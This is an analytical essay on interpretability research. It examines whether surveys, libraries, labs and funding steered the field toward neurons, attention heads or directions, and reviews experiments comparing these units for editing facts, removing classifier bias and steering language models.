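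The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 385 people for each kind of heading, or 770 in all. Detecting a 20-point effect would take about 95 for each. The researchers could also recruit students from machine learning courses, though students might follow a survey more closely than working researchers do.

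An experiment lasting a few days also can't show whether an effect lasts or spreads through a field. To test that, researchers could use a website to show different visitors the same survey under different headings, then follow their later work. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) offers a partial precedent. It compares people who declined an invitation to review a manuscript with people who let the invitation lapse and may never have read it. Those who declined later cited the manuscript's corresponding author 14% more often. Because such citations are rare, this amounted to only one extra citation a year for roughly every 480 people. A trial of headings might therefore need thousands of visitors, and someone would have to read their later papers to find out which interventions they had tried.

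## Whether categories and software directed interpretability research

Nobody has run such a trial on interpretability, and no bibliometric study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether a survey's taxonomy changed what its readers worked on. The available evidence consists of a few studies that count or map the field's papers, and the dates of important results, libraries and surveys. These dates establish the order of events but rarely what caused them.

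### Counting a field with unclear borders

Measuring a survey's effect would first require deciding which papers belong to the field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a large index of research, found only 24 papers. Elsewhere, the same search returned many papers unrelated to neural networks, and adding "neural networks" to it excluded relevant ones. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers at three venues in 2025, while *Mechanist* (2026) describes a collection of about 13,000 papers and blog posts.

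Category boundaries are also hard to draw in surveys, and sometimes researchers' practice settles them. Barez and colleagues include training data attribution, which traces a behaviour to particular training examples, even though it doesn't meet their two criteria for mechanistic research. They include it because researchers increasingly use mechanistic analysis to form a hypothesis about a behaviour's origin and data attribution to check it.

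Shared vocabulary is a poor guide to which researchers read each other's work. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) maps 3,628 articles with "explainable AI" or a similar term in the title and compares 231 pairs of themes. The themes had similar keywords in 103 pairs, but also cited similar works in only nine of those. Few papers on the inner workings of language models have such titles, so these figures may not apply to that research.

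The collection in *Mechanist* comes closest to the data a proper test would need. It sorts each item by object of study, application and method, and three people who checked 100 records found more than 90% of them accurate. With publication dates, a researcher could see whether safety work on directions grew faster after a survey than safety work on some other unit. Its purpose, however, is to supply an AI system that does interpretability research. If such systems come to choose experiments by looking up objects of study, a taxonomy could affect research without anyone reading a survey.

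### A critical review and a fall in probing

In 2022 Yonatan Belinkov published a critical review of probing. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) examined 337 studies of what transformers know about syntax. Among those that studied BERT, an early Google language model, and similar models, the number using probing fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, the year after Belinkov's review. Graichen and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of probing's limitations may explain the decline.

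The decline in probing studies has two other possible explanations. The total number of studies in the database also peaked in 2022, and researchers were moving from BERT to models like GPT. The drop in total studies can't fully explain the decline, since probing also fell as a share of all methods. The move to newer models might, if the people who studied them preferred other methods from the start.

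The criticisms were older than the review. By 2019 other researchers had shown that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. Belinkov's review may have mattered because it gathered these objections in one place. Graichen and colleagues have published their database, so someone could check whether the number of purely behavioural studies of BERT fell just as quickly. If it did, the review probably had little effect.

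Even a clear effect would tell us little about units of analysis, because Belinkov judged a method. Calling a method unreliable gives readers a reason to stop using it, which listing it under a heading does not.

### How far findings travelled

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) asked how much interpretability has influenced language research as a whole. They collected every paper from 2018 to 2023 at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, plus the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in total. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

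The replies suggest that interpretability considerably influenced respondents' work. Among respondents outside the field, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about models' capabilities and limits. Only nine of the 138 said it didn't affect their work. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than outsiders did, perhaps because outsiders mostly read its best papers.

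Researchers cited the leading interpretability papers mostly as background, less often for a method, and least often to compare results. The search engine Semantic Scholar labeled 22 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability as highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. Influence was easier to find in less well-known papers. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 outside papers that Semantic Scholar had labeled as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and about a third proposed new methods, including ways to reduce bias.

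This record covers findings and how they spread, so it is only indirect evidence about surveys. It ends in 2023 and omits machine learning conferences, posts on the forum LessWrong, and Anthropic's online papers.

### One word for two communities

Those omissions exclude most of one community. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups that study the insides of language models. One grew out of academic language research and held its first dedicated workshop in 2018. The other formed around concerns about AI safety and, until mid-2023, shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers.

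The word "mechanistic" has four meanings. In the narrow technical sense, a study must show how internal components cause the output. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals counts. The narrow cultural sense covers any work the safety community produces, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research.

Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. For vision models, this was a real difference in method. But academics who worked on language were already studying neurons, attention heads and probes, so when the safety community moved to language models in 2021, the label increasingly indicated who had done the research rather than which methods they had used.

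The resulting boundary between mechanistic and other work was sometimes odd. Activation patching is the usual name for resetting a component to measure its indirect effect. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to Meng and colleagues. He classed their method for editing facts as not mechanistic, even though it relies on activation patching. A newcomer who read only what the guide called mechanistic could have learned activation patching without learning about the editing method.

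Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that many guides began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, and that academics complained of newcomers "reinventing" probing and other tools. This is fairly good evidence that a category can limit what people read, but it is also evidence against the idea that surveys supply the units of analysis. If people who hadn't read the older literature still arrived at neurons, heads and linear probes, they can't have got them from its headings.

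### Neurons

We can check this more directly by looking at the history of each unit of analysis. Karpathy and colleagues (2015) found neurons that tracked a word's position in the sentence and others that stayed active inside quotation marks. Bau and colleagues (2019) then changed the tense of a translation by resetting the neurons responsible.

*NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, December 2018) presented a toolkit for this kind of work. The toolkit ranks neurons by importance and displays the words that activate each one most. Users can then set neurons to zero or another value and see how the translation changes. The paper also proposes reducing gender bias learned from the training data by finding the neurons responsible for gender and setting them to produce the desired gender.

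Other neuron-level interventions followed. Suau and colleagues (2020) made a GPT model write about chosen topics, and Dai and colleagues (2021) updated and erased individual facts. In November 2022, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi published the survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, which describes all three interventions as applications of neuron analysis. They had also helped write the translation study and the NeuroX paper, so largely the same group produced an early intervention, the tool and the survey. A shared interest in neurons explains all three without any influence from the survey.

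Later research is more informative, because the survey and the experiments favoured different units. Elhage and colleagues published work on superposition in the same year, which gave researchers a reason to look beyond neurons. Sajjad and colleagues themselves acknowledged the problem of polysemantic neurons. In 2023 several research groups turned to sparse autoencoders. The experiments apparently mattered more than the survey's choice of unit, though many people in the safety community may never have read the survey.

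### Attention heads and circuits

Attention heads could not become a common unit of analysis before transformers arrived in 2017. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces much of the work on heads to three papers from 2019. Clark and colleagues found heads that connected verbs to their objects, or a word like "her" to the noun it referred to. Michel and colleagues disabled BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. Voita and colleagues trained a model to learn which of its heads could be removed.

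At first, many researchers looked at which words a head attended to. Then Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing heavily attended words often changed little. This experimental dispute led researchers to intervene on heads instead of only looking at them, but the head remained the unit of analysis.

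Researchers next combined heads into circuits. Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated text. Wang and colleagues then traced the indirect-object circuit, which lets a model finish "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Nanda and Joseph Bloom released TransformerLens, a library that lets researchers read and replace the activations of many transformers through one interface.

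In 2023 Kenneth Li, who had also led the Othello study, and his colleagues used attention heads to make a model more truthful. They trained a probe on the output of every head and chose the heads whose probes best separated true statements from false ones. While the model was answering, they shifted the output of those heads in the direction associated with truth. The intervention uses heads to determine where to act and directions to determine what to add, so a survey sorted by unit could reasonably put it under either.

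In July 2024, Rai and colleagues posted their survey, which has circuits as a main branch. Kadem and Zheng published their review of head interventions in January 2026. By then, researchers had also used heads to suppress toxic output.

### Directions

Work on directions goes back to the word-vector arithmetic of 2013, and by 2015 researchers were training probes on word vectors. Mueller and colleagues describe an early intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who trained a probe on a language model's activations and used the probe's gradients to change them. The gradient shows how to adjust each activation to change the probe's answer, so researchers could use probes to alter models as well as read them. Subramani and colleagues (2022) and Turner and colleagues (2023) developed steering vectors, which engineers add to the activations.

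In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as flattery, malice and a tendency to invent facts. They find each vector by prompting a model to show the trait, prompting it again to avoid the trait, and taking the difference between the average activations. They can then use the vector to monitor the trait, steer the model away from it, or flag training data that would strengthen it. The flattery vector is a real counterpart to direction A in the two-neuron example.

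Mueller and colleagues' 2024 survey, which was sorted by unit, already included directions as a category before this well-known alignment intervention appeared. But the experiment that produced the refusal direction is a much more likely source for the intervention, because the two used very similar procedures and Andy Arditi worked on both.

### Did the surveys lead or follow?

The table gives the earliest examples from these histories. Here, "survey" means a survey in which the unit, or the main method for finding it, is central.

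| Line | Founding result | First intervention | First tool built for the unit | First survey | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2015: neurons that track quotation marks | 2019: changing the tense of translations | December 2018: NeuroX | November 2022: Sajjad and colleagues | Survey followed |
| Heads and circuits | 2019: heads with grammatical roles | 2019: disabling heads one at a time | 2022: TransformerLens | July 2024: Rai and colleagues on circuits; January 2026: Kadem and Zheng on heads | Surveys followed |
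| Directions | 2013: word-vector arithmetic | 2018: changing activations with a probe | 2024: pyvene, for subspaces | 2022: Belinkov on probing; 2024: Mueller and colleagues on directions | Surveys followed the first intervention but preceded persona vectors |

In all three lines of research, the first survey appeared at least three years after the first intervention, so surveys didn't start any of them. Surveys could still have affected how quickly each line grew or which interventions people tried later.

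The gaps depend on when a practice is taken to begin and what counts as a survey. Mueller and colleagues trace the practice of interpreting single neurons to 1986, which would lengthen the gap before the neuron survey. A looser definition of a survey would include Rogers and colleagues' 2020 review of research on BERT, which covered work on its attention heads and appeared two years before TransformerLens and three before the truthfulness intervention. Given these dates, the review might have encouraged the later work on heads.

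### Libraries and the units they support

Software is a more plausible influence on interpretability research than surveys, because it changes how much work an experiment takes. Mueller and colleagues observe that libraries "can implicitly prioritize certain types of mediators over others". TransformerLens has built-in support for interventions on neurons, heads and layers, while NeuroX favours neurons. Pyvene helps researchers find subspaces through alignment search.

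NNsight and an older library, Baukit, instead give access to the underlying model code. Researchers can use them to change almost any part of a computation, so no unit of analysis is much easier to study than another. But developers name the parts of their models differently, so code that resets an attention head in one model may need rewriting for another.

The observation fits how programmers work, but Mueller and colleagues give no usage figures to support it. They also aren't entirely neutral judges of the libraries, since David Bau, who wrote Baukit, co-wrote the survey.

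A small questionnaire gives the idea some support. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had picked the explainability method they used in a recent project. Respondents could give several reasons. Eighteen mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 popularity, and only 10 rigorous research behind the method.

About 71% of these respondents had used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output, so they were mostly not choosing among neurons, heads and directions. Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine learning conferences. Only 18% concerned feature attribution, while 31% concerned concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders. Convenience may matter less to the people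 who write such papers, since 77% of the papers proposed a new method, which presumably required new code anyway.

Like surveys, libraries also reflect earlier choices. Zhengxuan Wu published a version of alignment search in 2023, before leading the work on pyvene. In cases like this, the developer already prefers a unit of analysis and builds a library for it. The library can then influence other people by making that unit easier to try.

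Software's influence on what researchers study may not last. *ConceptTracer* (2026) presents a tool for studying individual neurons, partly because Neuronpedia, the public catalogue, centres on sparse-autoencoder features. It describes Neuronpedia as the only current application for exploring a model's representations interactively. NeuroX, which offered an interactive display of neurons in 2018, evidently didn't keep the field centred on them, and Neuronpedia's focus on features didn't prevent new work on neurons.

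Release dates would allow a better test. If software directs research, then after a library adds built-in support for a new unit, its regular users should begin to publish more on that unit than users of other libraries. The test would be stronger if the developers had added the unit for an unrelated reason, since otherwise they may be responding to users who were already interested in it.

### Models, laboratories, money and training

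The models available to researchers probably shaped interpretability research more than surveys or software did. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams could work out what each neuron and weight in a network did because the network was tiny. This became impractical as networks grew, and researchers turned to visualisation and later to probes. The attention head was a new unit of analysis, and it was also convenient because BERT had few enough heads to test one at a time.

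Graichen and colleagues show that availability can strongly concentrate research. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in their database, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. They attribute this largely to BERT's early release, good performance and suitability for many kinds of question.

Laboratories can redirect research by publishing one striking result. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that work from Anthropic "often becomes an MI [mechanistic interpretability] focus", and their example is the sparse autoencoder. Academics had published on sparse encodings of language since at least 2018, but a burst of follow-up work appeared after Anthropic reported promising results in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven examples from 2024 alone. Researchers must have been responding partly to the results themselves, which were better suited to the language models that people wanted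 to understand. Still, the merits of the unit of analysis alone don't easily explain the five-year delay.

Funding is easier to connect to the field's growth than to its choice of unit of analysis. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the prospect of funding and students encouraged academics to adopt the word "mechanistic". But researchers can adopt the word without changing what they study, and nobody seems to have sorted the grants by unit.

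A unit of analysis is more likely to spread through training programmes. Since 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has been an important way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Participants work with established researchers, so a mentor who prefers to study directions could pass that preference to several newcomers at once, along with code and a reading list.

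Researchers could compare the influence of mentors and surveys by asking former participants what they had read before their first project, which unit they used, and which unit their mentor was using at the time. If participants with the same mentor chose the same unit regardless of what they had read, the mentor's influence would explain their choice better than the surveys would.

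## Whether changing the unit changes which intervention works

A survey's influence on which unit of analysis newcomers adopt matters only if some units, such as neurons, directions or layers, lead to better interventions than others. Several experiments have compared units on the same task, but most also varied how the researchers searched for specific neurons, directions or layers, or how many labelled examples they used. Either change can affect the result more than the unit does.

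### Finding a fact and rewriting it

The best-known attempt to locate something in a language model and then edit it is now several years old. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. They used a method called causal tracing, which takes three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

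1. In a normal run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. The researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and will probably answer wrongly.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one activation vector, at one layer and one position in the text, to its value from the normal run.

indirect effect = probability of "Seattle" in run 3 − probability of "Seattle" in run 2

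Resetting a unit during a normal run shows how much worse the model performs without it, while causal tracing shows how much restoring one unit improves the output of a corrupted run.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, the feedforward blocks had effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention blocks. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name.

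They tested this conclusion with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix in one feedforward block. ROME treats the matrix as a memory that returns a "value" vector for each "key" vector it receives. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first find its key by averaging the matrix's input at the end of the name over 50 short random contexts. They then search for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, they alter the matrix so that the old key returns the new value:

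new output = old output + (new value − old value) × overlap with the key

The overlap, corrected for patterns that many keys share, is 1 for the key itself and 0 for an unrelated input, so an input with an overlap of 0.1 gets a tenth of the change. A survey sorted by unit would probably put ROME under layers, because tracing picks out a layer, but the edit's effect depends on a single direction in that layer's activations.

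On 10,000 facts from a standard dataset, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time, and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did so 99.6% of the time. On a harder set of false statements, Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases without changing answers about other subjects. The competing methods, including Dai and colleagues' edits to individual neurons, did only one or the other. But the neuron method also searched differently for where to edit and changed the model in a different way, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the unit alone.

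If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at that location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They traced each fact, edited it separately at nine different layers, and scored each edit:

rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

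The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits around layer 6 still changed them.

These percentages make tracing look a little worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was almost no variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. Tracing could have explained some of the remaining 41.5%, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most on an artificial task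 in which the model had to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject's name, as in causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They both traced and edited feedforward layers, so they never changed the unit. Their result shows that ranking these layers by indirect effect can be a poor way to choose which one to edit, even if the layer is a suitable unit. They warn that they used short factual prompts and two fairly small models, and that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

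Later work has questioned whether such edits change facts at all. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) compares ROME with neuron edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. ROME, which edits a direction within a layer instead of neurons, changed the targeted answer more reliably. But it did much worse on tests of symmetry (whether an edit also changes the fact stated in reverse) and synonymy (whether it carries over to different words with the same meaning). Even with the different unit, the edit still mostly changed an association between particular words.

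### Removing a bias from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as units for a repair closer to an alignment problem. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses using their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

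Using their method, SHIFT, the researchers first found the 67 SAE features that contributed most to the classifier's answers. A person looked at the text that activated each feature and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, for example because they promoted words associated with women. The researchers then set those 55 to zero. They also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because almost none of the neurons made sense to a person.

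To compare the units anyway, they used labels from the balanced data to find the 55 neurons and the 55 features most responsible for answers based on gender, and switched them off. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four that the classifier got wrong most often.

| Repair | Labels for the balanced data? | Profession correct | Gender | Worst group correct |
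|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with labels | Yes | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 SAE features, chosen with labels | Yes | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 SAE features, chosen by a person | No | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | No | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| New classifier trained on balanced data | Yes | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Features did much better than neurons, but the comparison has two flaws. The researchers set the features to zero but set the neurons to their average values, so they changed the type of intervention as well as the unit. And 55 features may be a much larger intervention than 55 neurons, since each feature is a direction that can involve hundreds of neurons. In the same paper, fewer than 100 features and SAE error terms accounted for most of Pythia's performance on a grammar task, while about 1,500 neurons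 accounted for only half. Switching off several hundred neurons might have removed much more of the bias, though it might also have done more damage.

The stronger evidence for features is that a person could choose them without labels. Gender and profession coincided perfectly in the training data, so no supervised method could have used those labels to learn a direction for gender alone. The SAE had learned its directions from ordinary text, where the two do not always coincide. Marks and colleagues also tried a method that classifies each biography by how closely it matches a list of concept vectors. It classified 67.7% of the worst-performing group correctly, which suggests other kinds of direction can help too.

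The choice of SAE adds another variable. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes circuits for the same classifier built once with a general SAE and once with a specially fine-tuned one. The diagrams include a symbol for error terms, which affect the answer but which the SAEs failed to capture. Someone reviewing a list of features could not judge these error terms.

### Detecting and steering with directions

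SAE features did much worse when compared with other ways of finding directions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Google's Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the supervised methods learned from 72 replies that a language model wrote to include the concept and 72 ordinary replies.

The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. Wu and colleagues combined these with a harmonic mean, which gives low ratings more weight. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.2, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

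| Method | Acts on | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | Weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | A direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | A direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | A direction | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | A direction | 0.917 | 0.157 |
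| Linear probe | A direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Five of these seven methods use the same unit, a direction, but their steering scores range from 0.098 to 0.543. An engineer who knows only that a method uses directions can therefore predict very little about how well it will steer. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, did best of the five, probably because they trained its direction to make the model produce the desired replies. The simple difference between averages, which other researchers also use to make persona vectors, scored less than half as high.

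Labelled data explains much of the difference in detection. Choosing an SAE feature with the 144 labelled examples, instead of by its automatic description, raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the 0.940 of an ordinary probe. The SAE often had a suitable direction for detection, but the descriptions failed to identify it. This test may have been too easy, though, because a classifier that only counted words, without access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. In Smith and colleagues' harder test, which used unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, SAE features chosen with labels did clearly worse than a probe.

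The probe was one of the best methods for detection and the worst in the table for steering. In a brain imaging study, Haufe and colleagues (2014) explained how this can happen. Suppose any mention of rugby raises neuron 1 by 1, while an unrelated disturbance raises or lowers neurons 1 and 2 by the same amount. Neuron 1 alone is then an unreliable sign of rugby, but subtracting neuron 2 from it cancels the disturbance, so training a probe would give the direction (1, −1). Adding that direction to the activations would also lower neuron 2, which mentions of rugby never do. The difference between the average activations with and without rugby is (1, 0), which is noisier for detection but moves the activations the way rugby does. A direction that works well for monitoring therefore may not work for steering.

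### A defence of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They kept the SAE directions but selected and labelled them differently. They searched posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions by topic, for features whose activity predicted a tag such as "baseball". They discarded rare tags and any features that a separate test suggested were unlikely to steer well, and kept the 50 best matches.

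On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. Randomly chosen features with their original descriptions did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported. Both sets used the same unit, so the improvement must have come from how the researchers selected, labelled and tested the features.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from better selection. The LoRA score was measured on Wu and colleagues' concepts, not the forum tags, and prompting also scored higher on the tags, which suggests the tags were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that features nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which easier tags alone wouldn't explain. They also tested the selected features under their original descriptions, and these still steered better than random features.

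In AxBench, using labels to choose features didn't improve steering at all. One likely reason for the difference is that Wu and colleagues fixed the concept and looked for the best feature, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep whichever pairs of feature and tag matched best. An engineer who wants to remove flattery also starts with a fixed concept, and she can't switch to another one just because the SAE has a better feature for it.

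Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend feature steering for products. They describe it as "controlled damage" to a model and think it is mainly useful for checking whether a feature's label is accurate.

### Several units under one search method

The cleanest comparison of units comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a two-part set of tasks for testing methods that locate things inside models. Mueller is also the lead author of the survey sorted by mediator.

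One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding a variable that people have already defined, such as the continent a city is on. For a prompt about Paris, the researchers replace the values of the units that supposedly represent the continent with values from a run about Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer. On questions about cities, swapping the entire activation vector scores only about 50%, because it changes the language along with the continent.

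The researchers searched neurons and SAE features in the same way, by training a mask, a set of on-off switches, to select the neurons or features that gave the most correct swaps on labelled examples. They compared both with alignment search, which uses the same kind of supervision to learn a subspace of any orientation. The table gives the average score over all layers, with the best layer in brackets.

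| Variable | Model | Whole vector | Neurons | SAE features | Learned subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | Gemma 2 2B | 48 (62) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 75 (85) |
| A city's country | Gemma 2 2B | 49 (57) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 57 (67) |
| A city's language | Gemma 2 2B | 45 (56) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 62 (70) |
| Position of the right answer in a science question | Gemma 2 2B | 43 (74) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 76 (88) |
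| The carried 1 in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

With the search and the labels held constant, SAE features did no better than neurons overall. This result seems to weaken the usual argument that researchers should abandon neurons because they respond to unrelated things. A mask can combine many neurons, and the combination may isolate a concept even if no single neuron does. The result is also in tension with the view, in the survey Mueller led, that neurons are a poor starting point for realistic models when computing power is ample.

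The learned subspace beat the neurons by 4 to 13 points on average, which Mueller and colleagues take as evidence that directions are generally the better unit. Some advantage was almost inevitable, because any set of neurons is itself a subspace. If the two methods can use the same number of dimensions, the best subspace can't do worse than the best set of neurons on the training examples. The experiment's new findings are that the advantage held on other examples and that it was moderate. SAE features are also directions, but they did worse than neurons, so the benefit comes from fitting the directions to the variable rather than simply from using directions.

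The other part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. The researchers scored either whole components, such as attention heads, or the individual connections between them, using the same slope-based estimate of the indirect effect. They kept the highest-scoring parts and measured how much the resulting circuit's behaviour differed from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. On this measure, zero is perfect and random circuits score about 0.7.

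Connections did far better than components. On the indirect-object task, in which a model must name the person who receives something, GPT-2 Small scored 0.03 with connections and 0.38 with components (lower is better). On hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.18 and 0.69. But the result depends partly on how the researchers measured circuit size. They counted each component as all its outgoing connections, so a circuit made of components reaches any given size sooner. This is reasonable if an engineer wants to change as little of the model as possible, but counting each component as one item would be fairer if she wants a short list of parts to inspect.

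A competition later in 2025 invited other researchers to improve on these methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods that transform the activations non-linearly were substantially better at locating variables, which suggests that even the best direction or subspace may be the wrong unit for some variables. But more flexible transformations are harder to interpret, because a powerful one might compute part of the answer instead of finding it in the model. In the circuit part of the competition, entrants gained most by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects, which improved the search without changing the unit.

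The benchmark has a narrower scope than its name suggests. The researchers define every variable in advance and supply labelled examples, so it doesn't test whether SAEs can reveal something nobody thought to look for, which was their main advantage in the bias experiment. It also doesn't test any repairs. A correct swap shows that a unit carries a variable, but Hase and colleagues' results suggest that the same unit may not be the best one to edit. Mueller and colleagues say they want to identify the methods that are best in general, "regardless of downstream application", but an engineer has a particular application in mind.

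### An experiment that could separate the causes

None of these experiments shows how much an engineer would lose by starting from the wrong unit. To find out, researchers would need to attempt the same repair while separately varying the unit, the search method and the amount of labelled data.

Researchers could take an open model for which SAEs already exist and choose perhaps ten faults to correct, including flattery. They would need several faults because a concept that happens to lie along one neuron would favour interventions on neurons, while another concept might favour interventions on directions. For each fault, they would give every method the same examples of good and bad replies.

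The researchers would first train the same kind of mask to select from neurons, attention heads, SAE features and a set of random directions. If neurons did no better than random directions, the model's own coordinates would not be special. To test how much the search method matters, the researchers would then keep directions as the unit and find them in several ways, such as training a probe, taking the difference between averages, and training on the repair itself.

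They would repeat all this with 0, 20, 200 and 2,000 labelled examples. With none, a person or a language model would have to choose units from their descriptions, as in SHIFT, and neurons would probably do badly. SAE features might also have an advantage with only a few examples, because picking one of 16,384 features takes as much information as 14 yes-or-no answers, while learning a direction from scratch in a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors means estimating 4,096 numbers. Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage of this kind in detection, including when data was scarce, but repairs could be different.

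The researchers would also need to intervene in the same way with every method and compare the repairs at similar levels of damage to tone, accuracy and fluency. Switching off 55 neurons isn't comparable to switching off 55 features, so they would vary the strength of each repair and record how much flattery it removed for a given amount of damage. They would test on prompts unlike those in the training examples, and include prompting and fine-tuning in the comparison, since prompting beat every direction in AxBench. If two units tied, they could follow a rule from Mueller and colleagues' survey and prefer the one that involves less of the model and works on a wider range of inputs.

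If intervening on neurons still removed less flattery than intervening on directions for the same side effects, even with the same search and 2,000 examples, then a survey that led engineers to choose neurons would have resulted in worse repairs. If the gap closed as the number of examples grew, the engineers could have kept working with neurons and collected more data.

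## What surveys organised by unit leave out

Comparing neurons with directions helps an engineer only if the fix she needs acts on one of them. Some causes of a model's behaviour have no natural place in a list of neurons, attention heads, features, directions and circuits. A few of these causes are inside the model but are too large for a single entry, or appear only in its weights. Others, such as the training data, are outside the finished model.

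### Features with several dimensions

Engels and colleagues found a circle for the days of the week. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are evenly spaced, about 51 degrees apart, going two days forward means rotating a point by about 103 degrees. An engineer who works with directions would look for a vector to add instead. The vector from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). Adding it to Friday gives (−2.12, 0.54), which is well outside the circle and closest to Thursday, so she has moved one day back instead of two days forward.

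Removing one direction doesn't work either, because she would have to remove the whole plane. If she removes only the horizontal axis, the seven days still have seven different heights, which later layers can use to distinguish them.

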